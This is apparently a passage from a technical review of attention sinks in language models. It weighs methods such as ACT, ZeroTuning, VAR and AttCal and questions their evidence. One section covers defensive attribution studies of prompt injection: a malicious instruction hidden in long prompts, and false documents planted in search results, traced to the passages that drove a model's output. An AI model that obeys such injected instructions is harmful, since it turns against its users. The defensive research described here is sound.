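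A stripe that disappears from the attention map may reappear at another token. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that in a model that takes both images and text, removing the image tokens that acted as sinks freed 0.0534 of the attention, and existing sinks in the system prompt (the instructions before the user's message) gained 0.0505, about 95% of it. This is a single example with image tokens rather than delimiters, but it shows why the analysis should track where the attention goes. In LLaMA2-7B, removing the first newline would probably turn the next period or newline into a sink, and if that token were also in document A, A's score might hardly change.

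### Confirm the claim by intervention

Even if the stripe doesn't follow the delimiter, attention alone can't show that a passage influenced the answer. That requires removing the passage and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use this to judge attribution methods. If $Y$ is the answer, $X$ the prompt and $X_{-k}$ the prompt without the $k$ highest-scoring passages, the drop is

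$$\log p(Y\mid X) - \log p(Y\mid X_{-k})$$

A larger drop means the method found more influential passages. A second test checks whether the scores predict the effects of removing random sets of passages. Attention averaged over all heads did poorly in Phi-3.5-mini, where the top-scoring token in one example seemed arbitrary.

Their alternative learns one coefficient per head from the measured effects of removing text. In principle, it can discount heads that attend mostly to sinks, although it can't distinguish attention to a newline from attention to a useful word within the same head. Training takes the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one run, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. Methods that learn from each prompt separately need at least 32 runs per prompt for similar quality.

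Wang and colleagues' comparison shows both the cost of intervention and one of its weaknesses. They hid the same malicious instruction in five places in each prompt and had every method name five suspect passages. On prompts averaging about 11,000 words, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.87 | 2.6 |
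| Five most attended tokens, averaged over 30 random subsets of passages | 0.99 | 21.7 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192.1 |

Removing one passage at a time probably did so badly because four copies of the instruction remained. When several passages may have the same content, the test has to remove them together. Learned coefficients aren't always better than a plain average. On a different task, with false documents planted among search results, they had a precision of 0.66, compared with 0.75 for average attention.

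Delimiter sinks complicate these tests further. Removing document A also removes its newline, and the answer could become less likely because the model lost a sink it relies on. The control is to remove only A's text, then only its newline. If the answer changes only when the text is removed, the text mattered.

Patching makes a smaller change by copying one internal vector from a second run into the first. For example, replacing only the newline's value vector would test whether that vector carries information. Patching requires one run to record the vector and another for each replacement, so testing every layer and head separately would take more than 1,000 runs in a model of this size.

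Outsiders can remove text from a closed model's prompt, but they can't read its attention. Wang and colleagues instead ran the prompts and GPT-5's outputs through Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's attention to choose five passages. Removing those passages from the prompts cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero. This confirms that the passages affected GPT-5's output, but it doesn't show which tokens GPT-5 attends to or whether any of them are sinks.

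## Does lowering attention to delimiter sinks improve a model?

If a delimiter sink takes useful attention away from other tokens, moving some of it back should make a model more accurate. Yu and colleagues presented the Attention Calibration Technique (ACT), the first method to target sinks after the first token, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. ACT changes attention weights while the model runs, without changing its parameters. Yu and colleagues report higher accuracy on most of their tests and conclude that many later sinks do harm, though the gains are easier to accept than that explanation.

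### How ACT works

ACT finds the sinks in each head with the threshold described earlier, $5/N$ for a prompt of $N$ tokens. For each query, it multiplies the weight on every sink except the first token by a constant $\beta$, usually 0.4. It then shares the freed attention among the tokens that aren't sinks, in proportion to their existing weights.

Let $S$ be the set of sinks in a head, and $S'$ the same set without the first token. For the query at position $k$, the new weights are

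$$\hat A_{k,t} = \begin{cases} \beta A_{k,t} & \text{if } t\in S' \\[4pt] A_{k,t} + (1-\beta)\Big(\sum_{s\in S'} A_{k,s}\Big)\dfrac{A_{k,t}}{\sum_{i\notin S} A_{k,i}} & \text{if } t\notin S \end{cases}$$

If the first token is a sink, its weight stays the same. The weight taken from the later sinks goes to the other tokens, so each query's weights still sum to one.

Here is one invented query. The last column shows a variant that splits the freed attention evenly between the two words.

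| Token | Original weight | ACT, β = 0.4 | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Newline | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| First word | 0.12 | 0.228 | 0.21 |
| Second word | 0.08 | 0.152 | 0.17 |

ACT reduces the newline's attention weight by 0.18. The first word had 60% of the attention on ordinary tokens, so it gets 0.108, and the second word gets 0.072. Both end up with 1.9 times their original weight, so the ratio between them stays at 3 to 2. Splitting the 0.18 evenly would change that ratio.

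The multiplier can be much larger in a head that attends almost entirely to sinks. If a head puts 0.60 of its attention on BOS, 0.38 on the newline and 0.02 on all the words together, ACT raises the words' share to 0.248, more than 12 times the original. If the head was attending to sinks because nothing in the text was relevant to it, ACT gives irrelevant words 12 times as much weight in its output.

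That may be one reason ACT doesn't suit every head. Yu and colleagues leave out the first two layers and the last one, where they saw different attention patterns. They test each remaining head by applying ACT to it alone and running the model on a sample of about 1,000 questions per dataset, with no worked examples in the prompts. They select the head if accuracy rises, then apply ACT to all the selected heads at once.

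### Testing one head at a time

The claim that later sinks do harm comes mainly from a test on single heads. Yu and colleagues lowered attention to later sinks in one head of Llama2-7B-chat at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy rose in 76.8% of cases, and the largest drop was 0.39 percentage points. On their project page, they make the strong claim that later sinks in most heads hurt performance.

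The test counts how often accuracy rose, which is weak evidence of how much it rose. About 710 of the roughly 930 heads in the tested layers improved the score. If each of those heads gained the model just one more correct answer on MMLU's full test set of 14,042 questions, and the gains added up, accuracy would rise by about 5 points. Changing the selected heads together raised it by 0.32 points, from 46.50% to 46.82%, or about 45 questions. Either the heads mostly fix answers to the same borderline questions, or many of the individual gains are noise.

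The 930 comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same questions and the same baseline score, so the 76.8% figure could be noise even though it is well above half. If the unmodified model happened to get slightly more than its share of borderline questions wrong, most small changes to it would appear to help. Lowering the weights of randomly chosen words in each head by a similar amount would test whether the effect is specific to sinks, but Yu and colleagues don't report such a control.

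A later test with more heads partly supports the idea that gains add up. Average accuracy on four datasets was 71.57% with no heads changed, 73.34% with 40% of the selected heads changed, 72.88% with 60%, 73.44% with 80% and 73.84% with all of them. The first 40% of the heads accounted for more than three quarters of the total gain, and adding the next 20% lowered accuracy.

### Results on larger sets of tasks

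The full method did better on other benchmarks than on MMLU. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and seven text-classification datasets, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Multiple choice, unmodified | Multiple choice, ACT | Classification, unmodified | Classification, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 62.08% | 63.80% | 66.99% | 68.46% |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 65.79% | 68.40% | 67.81% | 70.98% |
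| Mistral-7B | 73.20% | 77.01% | 72.92% | 73.65% |
| Llama-30B | 61.89% | 69.19% | 57.77% | 61.90% |

(Some of these averages are recalculated from the individual scores. For classification, the paper prints 65.07% and 66.36% for Llama2-7B-chat and 60.25% and 65.37% for Llama-30B, which don't match the seven scores it lists.)

Llama-30B, a first-generation Llama model, gained an average of 7.30 points on multiple choice, the largest average gain in the paper. Llama-30B and Mistral-7B each improved on all seven multiple-choice datasets, so their gains don't depend on one or two unusual results.

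ACT also helped on tasks where the model writes its own answer. On SQuAD v1, which asks questions about short passages, Llama2-7B-chat's share of exactly correct answers rose from 31.64% to 41.78%, and its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 47.88 to 64.30. The 13B model gained 4.12 and 2.57 points on the same measures. Both models also improved on SQuAD v2, which includes questions that the passage can't answer. (For the 7B model's exact answers on v2, the paper lists 4.36% and 19.52% but gives the gain as 5.16 points, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.)

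On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, ACT raised the 7B model's score from 6.272 to 6.406 and the 13B model's from 6.602 to 6.690. Yu and colleagues say that these gains close about a third of the gap to the next larger Llama 2. But they report no repeated runs, and scores for the same model can differ between studies. *ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on a different method, reports a score of 6.650 for the unmodified 13B chat model. That is 0.048 higher than in the ACT paper, a difference more than half the size of ACT's 0.088 gain on that model.

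### Which datasets supply the gains?

Two thirds of Llama2-13B-chat's gain on multiple choice comes from COPA, where the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. ACT raised the model's COPA score from 77% to 89%. Another third comes from HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending for a description and its score rose from 41.80% to 48.28%. Scores on the other five datasets fell by a combined 0.21 points.

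The unmodified 13B model's COPA score is also suspiciously low. The 7B model scored 85%, and the 13B model reached the same score without ACT after one worked example. With three or five examples, ACT made no difference to the 13B model's score. ACT may have helped the 13B model with a prompt it handled badly, as a worked example did.

Other large gains also started from scores near chance. In PIQA, the model chooses between two ways of doing an everyday task, so random guessing would score 50%. Llama-30B scored 55.44% without ACT and 67.46% with it. Without ACT, its average on multiple choice was slightly below that of the 7B chat model, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. Llama-30B was not trained to follow instructions, and its scores with these prompts probably understate its ability. In TREC, the model sorts questions into six types. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 11.80%,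 which is below chance, to 18.80%, which is slightly above it. TREC accounts for 68% of the 7B model's gain on classification.

A model can lose points for answering in the wrong form as well as for choosing the wrong answer. Han and colleagues describe sentiment questions to which Llama-3.1-8B answered "neutral" even though the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". Changing the model's attention to the first token led it to give a permitted answer. ACT's gains could also come from answers in the right form, including its gains on SQuAD, where extra words around a correct answer lower the score. Counting invalid or overlong answers before and after ACT would show how much this matters, but Yu and colleagues don't report those counts.

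If ACT partly corrects problems with the prompt, it should help less when the prompt contains examples. The gains on multiple choice, in percentage points, mostly fit that:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Llama2-7B-chat | Llama2-13B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 2.61 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

On classification, the 13B model's gain fell from 3.16 to 0.64 points, while the 7B model's stayed about the same up to three examples and then shrank. Another possible reason for the decline is that Yu and colleagues always selected heads using prompts without examples, so those heads may have suited longer prompts less well. They reasonably see it as a strength that the same heads still help at all.

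ACT doesn't help on every dataset. The paper compares the 13B model's accuracy with and without ACT on seven multiple-choice datasets, each tested with four different numbers of examples. ACT raised accuracy in 17 of the 28 comparisons, lowered it in eight and left three unchanged. The losses were small, at most 1.05 points, but they came on datasets where the model was already doing fairly well.

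The gains on COPA and CB may be too high if some of the test questions were also used to choose the heads. COPA has only 1,000 questions and CB, one of the classification datasets, has fewer than 600, so neither can provide 1,000 questions for choosing heads and a separate set for testing them. The scores suggest that the test sets were small. The Llama 2 results for COPA are all whole percentages, which fits 100 questions, and the CB results fit 56. Yu and colleagues describe the selection set as held out, but they don't explain how they sampled these two datasets.

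### What the controls show

Yu and colleagues tested several variants of ACT on MMLU with Llama2-7B-chat. One variant reverses the method and moves attention from ordinary tokens to the sinks. Two others change the temperature of the attention weights for every token except the first-token sink, to make the weights more even or more concentrated.

| Version | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46.50% |
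| ACT | 46.82% |
| ACT in reverse | 46.21% |
| More even attention (temperature 1.1) | 44.89% |
| More concentrated attention (temperature 1/1.1) | 44.06% |
| ACT, sharing the freed attention evenly | 46.49% |
| ACT, giving it only to the question | 46.10% |
| ACT, giving it only to the answer choices | 45.24% |
| ACT with β = 0.7 | 46.77% |
| ACT with β = 0.1 | 46.65% |
| ACT, 300 samples for choosing heads | 46.50% |
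| ACT, 600 samples for choosing heads | 46.56% |
| ACT, all samples for choosing heads | 46.91% |

The reverse method is the most direct control. It lowered the model's score by 0.29 points, nearly as much as ACT raised it, so the direction of the change matters. But the paper doesn't report whether heads were selected separately for the reverse method. If it used the heads chosen for ACT, a loss was almost certain, because lowering the sinks in those heads raised accuracy, and reversing a small change usually reverses its effect. A fair comparison would choose the best heads for each direction separately, and increasing attention to sinks might then help too.

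The temperature variants are weaker evidence because they change the balance among all the ordinary tokens as well as the weight on the sinks. Both did worse than the unmodified model. Yu and colleagues point out that the version with more even attention beat the more concentrated one, as one would expect if concentrated attention on later sinks is harmful. But a model trained at one temperature could easily be more sensitive to a change in one direction for reasons unrelated to sinks.

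The even split takes as much attention away from the delimiters as ACT does, but its accuracy was 46.49%, almost exactly the baseline. This result is harder to explain if the sinks are harmful, because lowering them was not enough to improve the model. Accuracy improved only when the freed attention went to tokens in proportion to their existing weights, which strengthens whatever the head was already attending to. Lowering the sinks may have helped, and the evenly spread attention may have added enough irrelevant content to cancel the benefit, but the experiment can't separate those two effects.

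Removing more attention from later sinks does not always improve the model more. At β = 0.7, ACT removes only 30% of that attention but achieves 84% of the full gain, while at β = 0.1 it removes 90% and achieves less than half. These results fit better with a small reduction helping and a large one starting to do damage than with attention to these sinks being simply harmful. The detection threshold made little difference. On the classification datasets, thresholds of $3/N$, $5/N$ and $7/N$ gave nearly the same average, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that sinks are clearly distinct from other tokens.

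The number of samples used to choose heads mattered much more. ACT gained nothing with 300 samples and improved noticeably only with 1,000. The improvement was largest when the selection used all available samples, presumably including questions in the test. With 300 questions, one extra correct answer raises accuracy by a third of a percentage point, so much of the selection would depend on luck. But if lowering sinks helped in three quarters of heads, even a poor selection would consist mostly of helpful ones and should bring some improvement. The lack of any gain with 300 samples therefore conflicts with the strong reading of the single-head test.

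### Tests outside the original paper

Independent evidence is scarce. Yu and colleagues released their code, including scripts for choosing heads and running the classification, multiple-choice and MT-Bench tests, but nobody seems to have published a replication of the Llama 2 experiments. Han and colleagues, none of whom worked on ACT, used it as a baseline on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

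| | Unmodified | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven classification datasets | 59.59% | 60.11% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 73.20% | 85.00% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 69.60% | 58.60% |
| Average of seven multiple-choice datasets | 58.84% | 59.15% |
| AQUA (algebra word problems) | 25.69% | 29.64% |

(The unmodified classification scores actually average 59.73%, which makes the gain 0.4 points instead of 0.5.)

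ACT barely changed the average scores, although it gained 11.8 points on SST-2 and lost 11 on BoolQ. The multiple-choice average rose only because of AQUA, and the other six datasets fell by 0.3 points on average. The AQUA scores are consistent with ACT answering ten more questions correctly out of 253.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the periods in Llama 3.1 carry information, which could explain the loss on BoolQ. If so, lowering attention to them could hurt most when the model has to read a passage. Nobody has tested this, and a drop of that size could also come from a change in how the model words its answers.

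The comparison may understate what ACT can do. Han and colleagues gave every method the same 500 validation samples, and the original paper found almost no gain on MMLU with 600 samples. Llama 3.1 also seems to lack strong delimiter sinks, which makes it a poor target for a method that lowers attention to them. The results still show that ACT's benefits don't carry over easily to a newer model under ordinary conditions. On the same classification datasets, a method that adjusted only the first token reached 71.44%.

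Practical obstacles may explain why so few others have tried ACT. It has to read and edit the attention weights, but fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full set of weights. Han and colleagues left ACT out of their tests on Qwen-2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-14B for this reason. Yu and colleagues say ACT adds almost no overhead during inference. That may be true when a program already computes the full weights, but not when using ACT means giving up a faster implementation.

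Two later papers repeat ACT's conclusion without adding new evidence about whether delimiter sinks do harm. *ART* (Luo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) cites ACT as evidence that reducing most later sinks can improve accuracy. It tests its own method, which changes attention in the first two layers, in a setup similar to ACT's, but compares it only with the unmodified models. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists ACT among methods that work without training and describes the sinks it targets as "non-beneficial".

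### Are the delimiters the cause?

Llama2-13B-chat gained more from ACT than Llama2-7B-chat on both multiple choice and classification, even though the 7B model has a strong delimiter sink and the 13B model seems to have none. If strong delimiter sinks were the problem, the 7B model should have gained more. Mistral-7B, whose period loses its massive activations when BOS opens the text, gained more than Llama2-7B-chat on multiple choice but less on classification.

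ACT's threshold also includes milder sinks, so ACT would have had some sink attention to lower in all of these models. The gains clearly don't correlate with the presence of a strong delimiter sink, but we can't check whether they correlate with the amount of attention ACT moved, because Yu and colleagues counted sinks only in Llama2-7B-chat.

Another possible explanation is that ACT helps by amplifying the output of some heads. Sinks often have short value vectors. If BOS and the newline in the worked example had value vectors of zero, they would contribute nothing to the head's output, and ACT would only multiply the contribution of the two words by 1.9. Choosing heads by accuracy would then mean finding those whose output should be larger for a particular kind of task. The extra weight would come from the newline, but attention to the newline would not have been harmful.

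The two explanations could be separated by splitting ACT's change into its two halves:

| Change to the worked example | BOS | Newline | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.228 | 0.152 |
| Lower the newline, give its attention to BOS | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Raise the words, leave the newline alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.228 | 0.152 |

The weights in the last row add up to 1.18. Ordinary softmax weights always add up to 1, but a program can set them to other values. If the newline lowers accuracy by adding something unwanted to the output, the change in the second row should raise accuracy, as long as the BOS token's value vector adds little. If the head's ordinary output was too weak, the change in the third row should work about as well as ACT. Each version would need its own set of heads, selected on questions that are not in the final test. LLaMA2-7B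 would be the natural first model to test.

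## What other methods redistribute attention, and how do they compare?

ACT reduces attention to later sinks and increases attention to ordinary tokens in the same step, so its gains could come from either change. Other methods combine these changes differently, so comparing them with ACT may help show which change produces the gains.

Su and colleagues divide these methods into two classes. Explicit redistribution follows a preset rule. If $S$ is the set of sinks, $T$ the set of tokens meant to gain attention, and $\alpha$ the share that each sink keeps, the new weights are

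$$\tilde A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \alpha A_{i,j} & \text{if } j\in S \\[4pt] A_{i,j} + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{|T|}\displaystyle\sum_{s\in S}A_{i,s} & \text{if } j\in T \end{cases}$$

If the sinks hold 0.30, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and there are two target tokens, each target gains 0.09. The second class, calibration, adapts the change to the input. Su and colleagues put ACT and ZeroTuning in this class. They put Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), a method for models that process images, in the first class, among methods that take all of the sinks' attention.

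These methods overlap, so it is more useful to compare them by which tokens lose attention, which ones gain it, and how each method chooses its heads. VAR removes 60% of the attention on sinks, as does ACT in its usual setting. Both detect sinks in each new prompt and redistribute the freed attention in proportion to existing weights instead of evenly. VAR chooses its heads anew for every query, whereas ACT fixes them in advance. ZeroTuning is the least adaptive of the three because it uses the same heads and the same factor for a whole dataset.

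One method in the survey, EVAS, increases sink attention instead of reducing it. It finds the early-layer head with the most concentrated sinks and copies that head's attention pattern to the other heads in the layer. Su and colleagues list EVAS among the methods that reduce false descriptions of images, so more sink attention can apparently help too.

### ZeroTuning: changing only the first token

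ZeroTuning, the method that Han and colleagues compared with ACT, multiplies the first token's weight $a_0$ by a factor $\gamma$ and rescales the row so that it sums to one again:

$$a_0' = \frac{\gamma a_0}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0}, \qquad a_j' = \frac{a_j}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0}$$

Every other token's weight changes by the same factor, whether it is a newline or a word. This table applies both methods to the invented query from the discussion of ACT:

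| Token | Original | ACT, β = 0.4 | ZeroTuning, γ = 0.5 | ZeroTuning, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Newline | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| First word | 0.12 | 0.228 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Second word | 0.08 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.053 |

With $\gamma = 0.5$, ZeroTuning raises attention to the words, as ACT does, but it also raises attention to the newline. If delimiter sinks were the main problem, this should be a poor way to improve a model.

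In every ZeroTuning column, the first word gets 1.5 times as much attention as the second, so within one head the method can't shift attention from a misleading word to a useful one. Han and colleagues describe a factor below 1 as sharpening attention to the remaining tokens and a factor above 1 as flattening it, which is true only of the absolute differences between weights. If the BOS value vector is close to zero, the method only scales the head's output. This changes the inputs to later layers, so their attention patterns may change.

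The method scales attention to the first token in individual heads and groups the heads by whether increasing that attention raises or lowers accuracy. It then searches for the best scaling factor $\gamma$ and applies it only to heads of the more common type, by default the top 40% of them. The useful direction depends on the task. Raising attention to the first token helped on SST-2 (sentiment), while lowering it helped on BoolQ (questions about a passage) and LogiQA (logic problems).

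The comparison with ACT covered only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also included Auto-PASTA, which uses a language model to pick out the important tokens in a prompt and then raises attention to them.

| Method | Average of seven classification datasets | Average of seven multiple-choice datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| ACT | 60.1% | 59.2% |
| Auto-PASTA | 63.7% | 60.2% |
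| ZeroTuning | 71.4% | 61.5% |

ZeroTuning is clearly ahead on classification, although LLaMA2-7B, which has a strong delimiter sink, would have been a fairer test of ACT. Still, the result shows that a method can get large gains from editing attention without singling out delimiters.

Much of ZeroTuning's gain depends on choosing which heads to scale. With one tuned factor for all heads, it reached 64.6% on classification, so head selection accounts for nearly 7 of the 11.7 points. On SUBJ, a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, uniform scaling raised accuracy only from 44.6% to 45.2%, while head selection raised it to 66.6%.

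Like ACT, ZeroTuning may mostly be fixing how the model responds to a prompt. On BoolQ, its gain shrank from 12.8 points without worked examples to 2.0 with one example and 1.6 with two. On SST-2, it corrected more than 80% of the mistakes in which the model's top answer had a probability below 0.5, but almost none of the confident ones. SST-2 allows only two answers, so the top probability can be below 0.5 only if the model also assigns probability to answers that the prompt doesn't allow.

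Han and colleagues compared ZeroTuning with ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model, on the 500 labeled BoolQ examples that ZeroTuning had used for calibration. Fine-tuning scored 81.2%, ZeroTuning 82.4%, and the two together 83.6%. If the test had 500 questions, which would fit most of the scores, ZeroTuning got six more right than fine-tuning.

Another version needs no labels. It picks the setting that minimizes the average entropy (uncertainty) of the model's next-token predictions. On five datasets it averaged 67.0%, compared with 67.5% for the labeled version and 59.0% for the unmodified model. Averaging over questions matters because the lowest entropy on a single question can belong to a wrong or invalid answer. In this test, the method chose its setting using the test questions themselves, but not their labels.

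The evidence on long prompts is weak. Han and colleagues inserted up to 300 irrelevant tokens after the first token, and SST-2 accuracy fell from 73.2% to 32.0% in the unmodified model but only from 91.6% to 85.4% with ZeroTuning. However, 300 extra tokens don't make a long context, and 32% is below chance on a two-way question, which again suggests that some answers were invalid.

### VAR: moving attention to an image

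Vision-language models turn an image into a series of tokens and place them in the prompt with the text. Some of these image tokens, usually in the background, become sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes VAR, a method that moves attention from sinks to the rest of the image.

VAR finds sinks with the activation test described earlier. It then chooses heads in two steps. A head must give the image at least 0.2 of its attention, and most of that attention must go to image tokens that aren't sinks. The required share is 50%, 80% or 90%, depending on the type of task. In the chosen heads, VAR collects a share $p = 0.6$ of the attention on all sinks and gives it to the set $V$ of ordinary image tokens:

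$$\Omega = p\sum_{s\in S}A_{i,s}, \qquad A'_{i,j} = A_{i,j} + \Omega\,\frac{A_{i,j}}{\sum_{m\in V}A_{i,m}} \quad\text{for } j\in V$$

Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to BOS, 0.10 to a newline sink, 0.05 to an image sink, 0.05 to ordinary text and 0.30 to ordinary image tokens. The sinks hold 0.65 in total, and VAR moves 60% of that, or 0.39, to the ordinary image tokens. They end up with 0.69, which is 2.3 times their original weight, while BOS falls to 0.20 and the newline to 0.04.

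VAR therefore reduces attention to delimiter sinks that pass the activation test. LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models in the paper, is built on LLaMA-2, so the first period or newline in its prompt probably passes. But unlike ACT, VAR also takes attention from BOS, and Kang and colleagues don't separate the effects of the different sinks.

VAR improved LLaVA-1.5-7B on all ten general benchmarks. On MM-Vet, which tests combinations of visual skills, the score rose from 31.1 to 33.7, and on GQA, a set of questions about scenes, from 62.0 to 63.5. Averaged over the nine benchmarks with scores from 0 to 100, the gain was 1.6 points. For the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, it was 0.7. (One of the hallucination results is harder to accept. Scores on MMHal-Bench rose from about 2.4 to more than 4 in all six models, yet the hallucination rate fell by only 0.6 to 5.9 points.)

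Two ablations on LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest that VAR's gains come from where it moves the freed attention and which heads it changes, not from lowering the sinks. Moving the freed attention to the image raised the F1 score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if objects are present in an image, from 85.9 to 86.5, while moving it to text tokens lowered the score to 70.3. When VAR changed all heads instead of only the selected ones, the model could no longer produce usable answers, and all its scores fell to zero.

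### What happens when only the sinks change?

A later experiment comes close to the test proposed at the end of the discussion of ACT, in which the sinks lose attention but the ordinary tokens don't gain any. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the main text sink. They removed these sinks by editing the keys. If $\hat u$ is the direction of the text sink's key, each image sink's key becomes

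$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(k_j\cdot\hat u - \mathrm{median}_{m}(k_m\cdot\hat u)\big)\,\hat u$$

where the median covers all image tokens. The edit leaves the rest of the key alone, as well as the queries and values. It applies to image tokens whose keys, measured relative to the average image key, have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the text sink's key.

In four models with strong image sinks and ordinary full attention, most of the freed attention went back to the text sink. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose from 0.57 to 0.67, while the largest share on any one image token fell from 0.25 to 0.04. The model's accuracy stayed at 73% on V\*, a test of finding small details. Across the four models, accuracy changed by at most three points. *VisiPruner* had reported the same return of attention to text sinks in a single example.

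Zhang and colleagues also tried forcing the freed attention onto the image, as VAR does. Attention to the object in question rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy didn't improve. VAR's original gains may therefore be specific to older models or to its choice of heads. The drop in gain from 1.6 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B to 0.7 in Qwen2-VL-7B fits the first explanation.

This result is for image sinks, not periods, so it can't settle whether ACT's delimiters do harm, but the same edit would work on text. Moving a newline's key away from the BOS direction would reduce the attention the newline receives, and softmax would return most of that attention to BOS. If accuracy stayed the same in LLaMA2-7B, the argument that delimiter sinks do harm would be much weaker.

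### AttCal: training the attention layer

AttCal changes the model's parameters. Liu's *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* treats attention weights as probabilities for deleting tokens. The method samples a few tokens according to those weights, deletes them from the input $x$ to get $x'$, and measures how much the result differs:

$$R = \|F(x)-F(x')\| - \lambda\max\big(0,\ \ell(x')-\ell(x)\big)$$

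$F$ is a small network that turns the model's output into a vector suited to the task, and $\ell$ is the task loss. The first term rewards deletions that change the vector a lot, and the second penalizes deletions that worsen the prediction. Training uses policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-reward choices more likely.

If the effects of separate deletions are roughly additive, the expected value of the first term is $\sum_i A_i B_i$, where $B_i$ is the effect of deleting token $i$. Training can increase this sum by moving attention to tokens with above-average effects. A period that doesn't affect a movie review's sentiment should lose attention. But if deleting a period disturbs the whole representation because it serves as a sink, AttCal could give that period more attention. Liu doesn't report results for delimiters separately.

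AttCal leaves most parameters unchanged but updates the attention projections, in the last layer according to the paper's overview, so the claim that the model stays frozen is only partly true. The last layer is an odd place to look for sinks, since Yu and colleagues excluded it from ACT because its attention was mostly local. AttCal is "annotation-free" only in the sense that nobody has to mark the important words, because the network $F$ still trains on the task's labeled examples.

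In the main results, Llama3-8B rose from 75.2% to 84.0% on SST-2 and from 74.1% to 86.7% on AG News, where the model sorts news stories by topic. The abstract gives a gain of up to 15.8% for this model, attributed in the text to SST-2, but the table shows a gain of 8.8 points on that task. The baseline is the original model, so the gains also include the benefit of training on the task.

AttCal's advantage over other trained methods is much smaller. On RoBERTa-base, a smaller model related to BERT, it scored 91.3% on SST-2, against 90.4% for the best alternative, and led by 0.25 points on AG News. An ablation meant to isolate the effect of the attention updates shows gains of 0.7 points on SST-2 and 1.7 on AG News, but its numbers are unreliable. AttCal's accuracy on AG News with RoBERTa-base is 84.8% in the ablation but 92.1% elsewhere in the paper, and the ablation's baseline accuracies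 for RoBERTa-base on both datasets are identical to those for Qwen3-8B.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Loses attention | Gains attention | How it chooses heads | Labels or training | Delimiter sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Sinks after the first token | Ordinary tokens | Accuracy on labeled questions | Labels | Lowers them |
| ZeroTuning | First token, or all others | All others, or first token | Accuracy or output entropy | Labels optional | Scales them along with the words |
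| VAR | All sinks, including BOS | Ordinary image tokens | Attention pattern of each query | Neither, apart from tuned settings | Lowers those with large activations |
| Key edit | Image sinks | Mainly the text sink | Direction of the keys | Neither | Leaves them alone |
| AttCal | Tokens with little effect when deleted | Tokens with a large effect | Trains the last layer | Both | No specific treatment |

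ACT is the only method here designed for sinks in the middle of a text. Its head selection takes a lot of compute because it tests about 930 heads on roughly 1,000 questions per dataset, or nearly a million runs. Han and colleagues report that ZeroTuning's search takes only four to five minutes on one GPU. Testing all 1,024 heads separately on 500 examples in five minutes would require about 1,700 runs per second, so their search presumably uses fewer examples or some other shortcut.

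### Why preserve sinks if lowering them can help?

Many memory-saving methods do the opposite of ACT and preserve sinks. The best-known evidence for preserving them is that Llama-2-13B failed when its first few tokens dropped out of the cache. Su and colleagues describe later methods based on this idea. *DuoAttention* keeps the full cache for heads that retrieve information from far back, and only the sinks and recent tokens for the other heads. *KVSink*, *IntactKV* and similar methods store sinks at full precision while compressing other tokens to as little as two bits per number.

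These findings can coexist partly because they often concern different tokens. Most preservation methods are designed for sinks at the start of the text, and ACT doesn't change the attention on the first token. But methods such as *KVSink* also detect sinks later in the text, so they may protect the same newline whose attention ACT would reduce.

Deleting that newline removes its key and value for every later query, and softmax then divides the attention it would have received among all remaining tokens in proportion to their weights. ACT instead reduces the newline's weight only in selected heads, leaves its value vector available, and redistributes the freed attention only to non-sink tokens.

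The difference can go in an unexpected direction. Take the earlier head that gives 0.60 to BOS, 0.38 to a newline and 0.02 to all the words:

| Change | BOS | Newline | Words | Change in the words' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | – |
| Delete the newline | 0.97 | – | 0.03 | 1.6 times |
| ACT | 0.60 | 0.152 | 0.248 | 12 times |
| Delete both sinks | – | – | 1.00 | 50 times |

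Deleting the newline barely affects the words as long as BOS remains to absorb the attention. ACT disturbs this head far more, even though it keeps the newline, so it is important to choose which heads to apply it to. Deleting both sinks forces the head to output a mix of words that previously received little attention.

How much a method changes attention also matters. Han and colleagues improved a model on some tasks by moderately reducing attention to the first token, but when they reduced it almost to zero, the same model tended to repeat a single answer.

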